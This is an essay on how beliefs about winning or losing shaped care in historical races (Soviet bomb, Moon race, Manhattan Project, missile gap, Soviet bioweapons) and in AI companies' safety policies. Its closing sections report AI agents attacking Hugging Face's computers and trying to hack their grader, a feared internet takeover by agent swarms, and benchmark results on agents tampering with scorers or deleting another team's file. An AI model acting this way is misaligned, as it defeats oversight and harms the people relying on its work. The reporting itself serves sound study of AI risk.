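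One episode suggests that hurry contributed to this harm. In early 1949, leaks forced the first reactor to shut down. Its managers could have waited for fresh uranium, but they had workers pull out tens of thousands of highly radioactive fuel slugs for reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, joined in.

Ignorance was another cause. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposure to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials". But it also reports that doses at Mayak were substantially larger than those at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, which had started four years earlier with no earlier plant to learn from. Hanford's builders were also in a hurry, because they feared a German bomb. The Americans had more money and better equipment, and the Soviet state, which used prisoners to build Mayak, was more willing to sacrifice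 its own people.

The race to build the first bomb probably wasn't the only cause of the exposure either, because average doses were still about 0.3 sieverts two years after the test, when the Soviet Union was trying to build up a stockpile. Workers and villagers, rather than Stalin and Beria, bore almost all of the harm. In the models, even a tiny penalty for recklessness makes a racer with no hope of winning careful, but only if the people who make the decisions bear the penalty.

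Formal cooperation failed here too. In June 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Like Churchill's naval holiday, the American plan would have required the side that was behind to stop. The Soviet Union would have stopped its own project while the United States kept both the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them.

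### The Moon race while both sides could still win

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but it entered the race to land people on the Moon late. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost enthusiasm for the idea when the designer Sergei Korolev estimated its cost at the equivalent of $40 billion, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*. The government took up the American challenge only in August 1964, three years after the United States had begun, according to Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*.

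Both programmes had fatal accidents in early 1967. In January a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA had accepted their spacecraft with more than a hundred significant engineering changes unfinished. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. The Soviet Union had launched him even though all three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone badly wrong.

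Both sides then stopped flying people for about a year and a half or longer to make repairs, even though the race was still close. A space programme that has a fatal accident loses its crew, its spacecraft and much of its reputation, so the accident can slow it more than the missing precautions would have.

Competition still pushed both sides to take chances. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon, although no crew had flown in a redesigned Apollo spacecraft. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, and on its second flight it had shaken violently and lost two engines. One reason was intelligence that the Soviet Union might soon send its own crew around the Moon. Another was that the lunar lander was late, and waiting for it would have threatened President Kennedy's deadline of landing by the end of the decade. That deadline would have put pressure on NASA even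 if the Soviet Union had dropped out.

The Soviet threat was real. In September 1968 an uncrewed spacecraft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and returned with two live tortoises. Several parts of its guidance equipment failed on the way, and it came down in the Indian Ocean instead of on Soviet territory. According to a history published by NASA, the programme's leaders then planned to send a crew in January 1969 if two more uncrewed flights succeeded. The first of these, Zond 6, lost cabin pressure and crashed in November.

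Soviet managers could then have gambled on sending cosmonauts around the Moon before Apollo 8, which made the trip in December. Although they were behind and this was their last chance to be first, they held the cosmonauts back and kept to their rule that the spacecraft must first fly successfully without a crew.

The Soviet Union took a bigger risk with its Moon rocket, the N1. The designers had never fired the 30 first-stage engines together on the ground. daviddarling.info's *N-1* calls the rocket's first flight, in February 1969, a "huge gamble" in a "desperate bid to get to the Moon first". The rocket failed just over a minute after launch. A second N1 fell back and wrecked its launch pad on July 3, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed.

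But the Soviet Union had decided against a test stand for the whole first stage years earlier, when it could still hope to win and wanted to save time and money. The rocket also carried no crew. The missing test is therefore better evidence of how a close race and a tight budget affect care than of how believing the race is lost affects it.

### The years after the Moon landing

After Apollo 11, Soviet officials suggested that their country had never been racing to land people on the Moon and preferred space stations and robotic probes. The Soviet Union kept its landing programme secret until the late 1980s. *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011), the memoirs of a senior Soviet designer, has a chapter called "We're Behind, but We're Not Giving In" and a later one called "Long-Duration Space Stations Instead of the Moon".

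The change of goal came more slowly than the public denial. The N1 flew again in 1971 and 1972, and failed both times. Meanwhile, engineers were preparing a version whose engines, unlike the originals, could each be test-fired and then flown. Once the Americans had landed first, a delay mattered less and there was more time for testing. But three failures had also shown how badly the rocket needed better engines, so losing the race may not have been the main reason for the extra care. The leadership halted the programme in 1974, before the improved rocket could fly.

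Space stations gave the Soviet Union another chance to be first. It developed its first station, Salyut 1, in little more than a year and launched it in April 1971, two years before the American Skylab. In June three cosmonauts spent about three weeks aboard. As they returned in Soyuz 11, a valve opened in space and let out their air, killing all three. They wore no pressure suits because the cabin was too small for three people in them.

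These deaths are probably not evidence that losing the Moon race made the Soviet Union careless. The decision to fly Soyuz crews without suits dated from when the Moon race was still close, and the valve fault could have killed a crew earlier. Salyut was also part of a new race, which the Soviet Union was winning. Accidents are a poor measure of how careful a programme is when they happen, because they can result from choices its designers made years before. After Soyuz 11, the Soviet Union flew nobody for more than two years, then reduced crews to two and gave them suits.

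NASA also slowed down after winning the race to the Moon. It had launched crews every two or three months in the first half of 1969, but waited four months after Apollo 11 to launch Apollo 12 and another five to launch Apollo 13. In 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings. NASA had less reason to hurry after the first landing, but it also had less money. Its budget had peaked in 1966 as the costs of the Vietnam War and domestic programmes grew, so winning in 1969 can't explain why the cuts began.

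Cooperation became easier once the Moon race was over. In 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint US-Soviet expedition to the Moon, but nothing came of it. In 1972 the two governments agreed to a joint flight, and in July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit. One purpose was to develop docking equipment that would let either country rescue the other's crews. The preparations also required Soviet engineers to explain to NASA what had gone wrong on Soyuz 11.

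The end of the race removed an obstacle to cooperation, but it was probably not enough by itself. The two governments cooperated because they wanted a visible symbol of détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension. They approved the flight at the 1972 Moscow summit, where they also signed agreements limiting nuclear weapons. When relations worsened at the end of the decade, plans for further joint flights collapsed, although nobody had restarted the race to the Moon.

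### Why one lost race sped up and two slowed down

The features of the prize explain more than the fact of defeat.

| | Germany and battleships | Soviet Union and the bomb | Soviet Union and the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of carrying on | Low, because Britain could outbuild each increase | High, because a few bombs could deter an attack | Low, because the prestige went mostly to the first landing |
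| Harm from the rival's victory | Lasting British control of the sea | A possible threat to the state's survival | Embarrassment |
| Other contest available | An army race on land | None that gave the same protection | Space stations |

The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War rivals in 1969, but the Soviet Union could accept an American Moon landing but not an American monopoly on the bomb. Enmity in the models' sense therefore depends on what the winner can do with the prize as well as on how much the two countries dislike each other. Better relations would lower it, and so would limits on what the winner could do to the loser.

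Actors can give up a losing race more easily when they have another to enter, but the danger may move to the new race. Germany moved money from its fleet to its army, and the army race raised tension across Europe just before the First World War. The Soviet Union moved engineers from its Moon program to a hurried space station. Someone who looked only at battleships or lunar rockets would have seen a race winding down and missed the danger in the new one.

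These are three famous cases out of many. Beliefs about who was winning affected them, but so did budgets, wars and changes of leader. None closely matches the models in which a laggard's accident could ruin both sides. The harm at Mayak fell mainly on Soviet citizens, and the N1's failures hurt only the Soviet programme, so neither gave the Americans a reason to slow down or the Soviet Union a reason to protect its rival's victory.

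## Races run on false beliefs about the rival

In three twentieth-century races, one side was badly wrong about how far its rival had got, or about whether the rival was racing at all. The outcome of the race to the Moon, by contrast, was public knowledge in July 1969.

A mistake of this kind can make a racer take unnecessary risks. In the 2013 model, with enmity set to 1, a leader that is 1 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster to beat a rival that can't catch it.

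### The German bomb that nobody was building

German scientists began studying uranium for the army in September 1939. They faced little pressure for results until the winter of 1941–42, when Germany's run of quick victories ended and the army's weapons office first asked them when it could expect a nuclear weapon, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would need vast resources and would not be ready soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale. The physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed similar doubts to the armaments minister, Albert Speer, at a meeting in June 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Germany put its money into the V-2 rocket instead.

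Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its wartime nuclear research cost an estimated 10 million marks, while the American Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars. They find that nobody in Germany properly worked out how a bomb would function. The historian Mark Walker instead thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with what they had, but both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

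Germany considered an American bomb extremely unlikely, so it thought there was no race, not that it was losing one. This belief lasted until August 1945, when German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg first suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, according to the secret recordings quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

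American scientists had made the opposite mistake. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that the Germans were as clever and determined as his own colleagues. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for speeding up the American work.

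### Evidence the Allies could not bring themselves to trust

Any good scientific library held signs of Germany's weakness. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who had helped to show that a bomb was feasible, followed the journals in the early years of the war and found them reassuring. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. Its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require.

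The Americans were harder to convince. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific director, examined a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point about uranium. Popp and colleagues report that he warned the ignorance might be feigned. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, had written in January that he couldn't accept the British view as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material. He also worried that Germany might use forced labour and skip safety precautions to go faster.

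In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of Allied soldiers and scientists searching for German nuclear secrets, captured documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to get one in a reasonable time. He later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. But Wellerstein writes that Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time, and that Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

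### Why the project outlived its rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that there would be no German bomb, he asked to leave. He was the only scientist at Los Alamos to do so, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

According to *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat later learned that others stayed most often because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He couldn't debate his own reason for leaving with his colleagues, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss it. The official story was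 that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The project's leaders had also found other purposes for it. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing that race in the past tense and citing it as a reason for the money already spent. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 that summer, and Popp and colleagues think that by then nobody could seriously have considered stopping.

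Correcting the belief changed very little because the money had already been committed and the factories built. An earlier correction might have mattered more. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had helped alert President Roosevelt to the danger of a German bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Could the test set fire to the air?

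At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If this released enough energy, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the danger with Compton, who was warning of German bombs that same summer.

In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that igniting the atmosphere would have been "the ultimate catastrophe", and that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it, according to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In the terms of the worked example, Compton's enmity was below 1 even towards Nazi Germany.

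According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer decided that only further experiments could confirm that the bomb was safe. The project relied on calculations instead. Hans Bethe, its chief theorist, estimated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was very low. But when the first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

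Later calculations and measurements supported Bethe. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues calculated that hot air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, but they wanted better experimental evidence. In the early 1950s scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee gathered that evidence with a specially built accelerator and found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

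Emery-Xu and colleagues present the Trinity test as a case of speed winning over safety. The evidence for this is mixed. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain of the calculation, and that at the test he was worried about a component he had helped design. Someone that sure of a calculation sees little value in waiting for a measurement. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb explains why the project had hurried for the previous three years, but not why nobody waited in July 1945, when the war with Japan was still going on.

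### Boasting about missiles

Soviet leaders later tried to create a false belief. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production was under way. An earlier Soviet deception, at an air show in 1955, had helped convince Americans that they were behind in bombers, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

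*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) describes the Soviet missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets reasoned that if the United States thought it was far behind, it might decide against a build-up and give in to their demands.

American analysts believed much of what they heard. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted as fact that mass production of missiles had begun. The next table compares the official American forecasts approved in February 1960 with the actual numbers, as given in *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

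| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the intelligence agencies | Forecast by the US Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies approved these forecasts, they had not identified a single Soviet launch site. A panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but by August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. Soviet leaders had in fact chosen to deploy very few of their first missiles, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model.

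Khrushchev's boasts only partly explain the error. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also blame Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. British analysts had very similar evidence and made better estimates of the ICBM force, which suggests that American assumptions contributed to the error.

Spy planes and satellites eventually gave the Americans a clearer view. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, as recorded in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a large missile force. Acting aggressively can therefore make a bluff about military strength more believable. The United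 States had about 40 missiles at the time, ten times the actual Soviet number.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes, and the Soviet boasts did not make it accept inferiority. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs, but it had built only about 40 of them when it learned it was ahead. The false belief helps explain why the build-up began, but not why it continued for years after 1961. It may have continued partly because the agencies still expected the Soviet force to grow. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and this time they were right.

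### A rival that had left the race

Soviet officials made a different mistake about biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Both countries signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat.

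Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. American deception may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has claimed that US intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If Garthoff is right, the United States helped to sustain a Soviet programme that its renunciation might otherwise have discouraged.

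In April 1979, more than nine years after the United States had left the race, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, according to the investigation Matthew Meselson and colleagues published in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

It is hard to say how much the false belief contributed to these deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said the fear of being caught by the United States had led them to favour speed over safety. But in Alibek's second-hand account of the accident, workers failed to replace a filter, which could happen in a laboratory under no pressure. Even if the Soviet government had believed Nixon, it might have expanded its programme to gain a weapon that its enemy no longer had.

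### Four cases that are meant to fit a model

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical races by the size of the gap between the laggard and a capable leader, and by whether capabilities were public. They then grade the risk the laggard took. For the missile race, they use the gap the United States believed existed.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the ICBM race |
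| Public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern matches the model's main idea, that openness helps when racers are far apart and hurts when they are close, but the cases themselves support it less well.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, then gave them up. Its secrecy may well have avoided provoking its neighbours. But South Africa was far behind the superpowers and had no close rival, so the case is weak evidence of how close rivals behave when they can't see each other's progress.

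In the space race, the United States did rush to answer a public success, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. The first American attempt failed in December 1957. In the table, Sputnik is classed as evidence of a small public gap and the first Soviet ICBM as evidence of a large private one. But the Soviet Union launched its early satellites with essentially the same rocket as that ICBM, and both achievements alarmed Washington in the same autumn.

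"High risk" also means something different in the missile case. The model is about accidents caused by neglected precautions, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the number of missiles the United States built, and a country can build 1,000 missiles carefully. The model also leaves out deception. A racer in it may not know its rival's capability but knows the true odds of each possibility, and Khrushchev was trying to make the United States misjudge those odds.

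The treaty fits the idea that a large, visible gap discourages racing, although India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite such a gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to high enmity. But most treaty members stayed safe by not racing, whereas in the model a hostile laggard with almost no chance of winning still races and takes few precautions.

The Manhattan Project isn't in the table and would fit it poorly. Capabilities were secret and the Americans thought the gap was small, which should have meant low risk, but they raced as hard as they could. The American bomb project, the missile build-up and the Soviet biological programme share a simpler pattern than the table suggests. In each, people responded to the rival they imagined, which was usually a strong one.

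### Who gains from a false belief

A weak racer may exaggerate its strength in the hope that its rival will give up. In the contest model described earlier, a weak racer spends 0.04 and a strong one spends 0.16. If the weak racer convinces its rival that it is spending 0.25, the rival thinks the race is close and raises its own spending to 0.25. The rival spends less than 0.16 only if it believes the weak racer is spending more than 0.64, sixteen times the true amount. If the prize were worth four times as much to the rival, the weak racer would have to claim 81 times its true spending to make the rival spend less than it would if it knew the truth.

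A smaller bluff backfires because it makes an easy race look close. Something similar happened to Khrushchev, who convinced many Americans that they were behind, but not that they were too far behind to catch up. The United States had the money and the motive to try.

Khrushchev's boasts let him make demands over Berlin for about four years as if he had a large missile force, while his engineers worked on a better missile. New American estimates then exposed the bluff just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head, leaving the Soviet Union visibly behind a rival that was building faster than before. The Soviets had hundreds of medium-range missiles, but these could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. Many historians think this weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent some of them to Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The failure of a bluff can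 therefore lead the side that is behind to take dangerous risks instead of stalling.

People on the deceived side may also benefit from the false belief. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Similarly, Wellerstein argues that Groves found it convenient to stress how uncertain the intelligence was, since even the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. Such people can keep the belief alive without lying, just by demanding more proof that the rival is weak than that it is strong.

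This limits how much honesty can help. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But its few launch sites were easy to destroy, so revealing them would have been risky. Rivals may also not believe an admission of weakness. The Americans suspected that Germany's published papers were a trick, and Soviet officials thought the same of Nixon's announcement.

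People changed their minds because of evidence they had collected themselves. The Alsos team searched German laboratories, and American satellites photographed Soviet launch sites. Alibek stopped believing in an American biological weapons programme after he visited the suspected sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found nothing. Nixon had truthfully announced the programme's end twenty-two years earlier.

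## AI companies whose safety rules depend on their place in the race

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, have both published rules for what they would do if they fell behind or pulled ahead. The rules show what each company was willing to promise, but they don't prove what either believes or how it would act.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

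OpenAI's promise would require it to join the leader if it thought a careful rival had beaten it. The promise wouldn't apply if the likely winner was careless or hostile. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was careful enough, at the point when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

OpenAI's promise to help a careful winner could make a race safer if rivals believed it, because OpenAI was in effect claiming to have very low enmity towards such a winner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a rival with enmity 0.5 can reach a safety level of only 0.2. If the rival's enmity is 0.1, the same leader can take full precautions.

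OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company's structure kept its incentives sound, partly through this promise and a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that it would no longer step aside either. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company may have dropped the promise from its current principles without formally withdrawing it. Also in April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring.

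Events in 2026 came close to testing the promise. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which presents itself as a model of responsible development, was winning the AI race. OpenAI kept competing and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because it may not have thought that it was behind or that Anthropic was likely to build AGI within two years.

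### Loosening safeguards when a rival is careless

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI has since called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

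OpenAI could most easily argue that overall risk hadn't increased when the danger is misuse, since a criminal who already has an unguarded model gains little from another. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a system that escapes its developer's control adds danger regardless of what other companies have released.

This clause doesn't depend on who is ahead. It would let OpenAI loosen its safeguards while leading if a minor rival was reckless, but not just because it had fallen behind a careful one. If every developer followed the same rule, safeguards could weaken towards the level of the least careful developer, but not below it.

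### Anthropic's duty to delay while it leads

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That promise applied whatever its rivals did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

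The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one promise conditional on Anthropic being in the lead. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

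A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider a model highly capable if automated research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has no duty to delay if it leads with a less capable model.

Delaying shrinks the lead that makes the delay necessary. Suppose Anthropic is seven months ahead and counts anything above three months as a significant lead (the policy gives no figure). If its rivals keep up their pace, its promise would require it to delay for about four months. After that it could resume, even if it still had no strong argument that the risk is contained.

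Anthropic's duty to slow down also begins only when it has clear evidence of a lead, but ends as soon as it stops believing it has one. Developers keep new models secret for a time, so Anthropic could be far ahead without having that evidence.

Another promise applies wherever Anthropic stands in the race. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The promise doesn't bind Anthropic if even one of those competitors can't show this.

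If Anthropic were behind in the race, it would still face some obstacles to releasing a dangerous model. If it relied heavily on the argument that other developers were creating similar risks anyway, it would need explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It would also have to publish a comparison with its competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where it has not promised to.

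Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned earlier commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if it would be dangerous. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

The next table shows what each rule would require of a company that believed it had lost.

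| Rule | If the likely winner is careful | If the likely winner is careless |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise | Stop competing and help the winner | Nothing |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Keep its safeguards | May loosen its safeguards, on conditions, once the rival has released a high-risk system |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Delay until its precautions match its rivals', if all of them are careful | No promised delay |

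These rules depend more on how careful the rival is than on how likely the company is to win. A company with no chance of winning could take full precautions, because hurrying would gain it nothing. Yet Anthropic doesn't promise to delay any more when the race is hopeless than when it is even, and only OpenAI's 2018 promise commits a company to giving up because it is losing.

### A leader that slowed down

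In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

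The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two need the cooperation of rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had likewise described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

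The pretraining delay announced in the second essay did slow Anthropic down. The company moved the start back by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's files and improve its alignment. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

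It is unclear whether Anthropic delayed because it felt safe in its lead. It was ahead, but Amodei was describing a close race. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the American companies worry less about Chinese developers catching up because they have made it harder for those developers to train on their models' answers. If so, a more comfortable lead did contribute to the delay. Another commenter wonders whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time on other work anyway. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised, and has begun working with, might be able to.

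The delay may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland says his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so delaying pretraining by two to three weeks postpones them by only one day. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure, and six weeks of security work could be worth far more than a postponement of 2 or 3 days.

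Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones could slow progress more, because it applies to every such model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, the AI Futures Project expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent support. The wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon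 who offers to slow to 85.

### Would a safety-minded company accept defeat?

Amodei argues that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that thinks this way has a safety reason to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place.

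A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers illustrative numbers for how such a company should act when it is losing. A company might think there is an 80% chance that things go well if it gets to powerful AI first, but only 60% if a rival does. If it has an even chance of winning, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), compared with 60% if it drops out.

Now suppose the company makes everyone hurry by staying in the race, which lowers both figures by two percentage points (an invented amount). Racing still gives 68% if the company has an even chance of winning, but only 59% if its chance is 5%. It should drop out once its chance falls below 10%. A company that races only because it trusts itself more than its rivals should therefore become more willing to stop as it loses hope of winning. But until such a company is clearly losing, outsiders may be unable to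 tell it from one that simply wants to win.

### Do trailing AI developers take less care?

The leading companies tend to get better safety ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and Musk's xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. The grades relied partly on what companies publish about their safety work, so a developer could lose marks for secrecy as well as carelessness.

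Tests of the models show a similar pattern. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

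| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Open models (which anyone can download) from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

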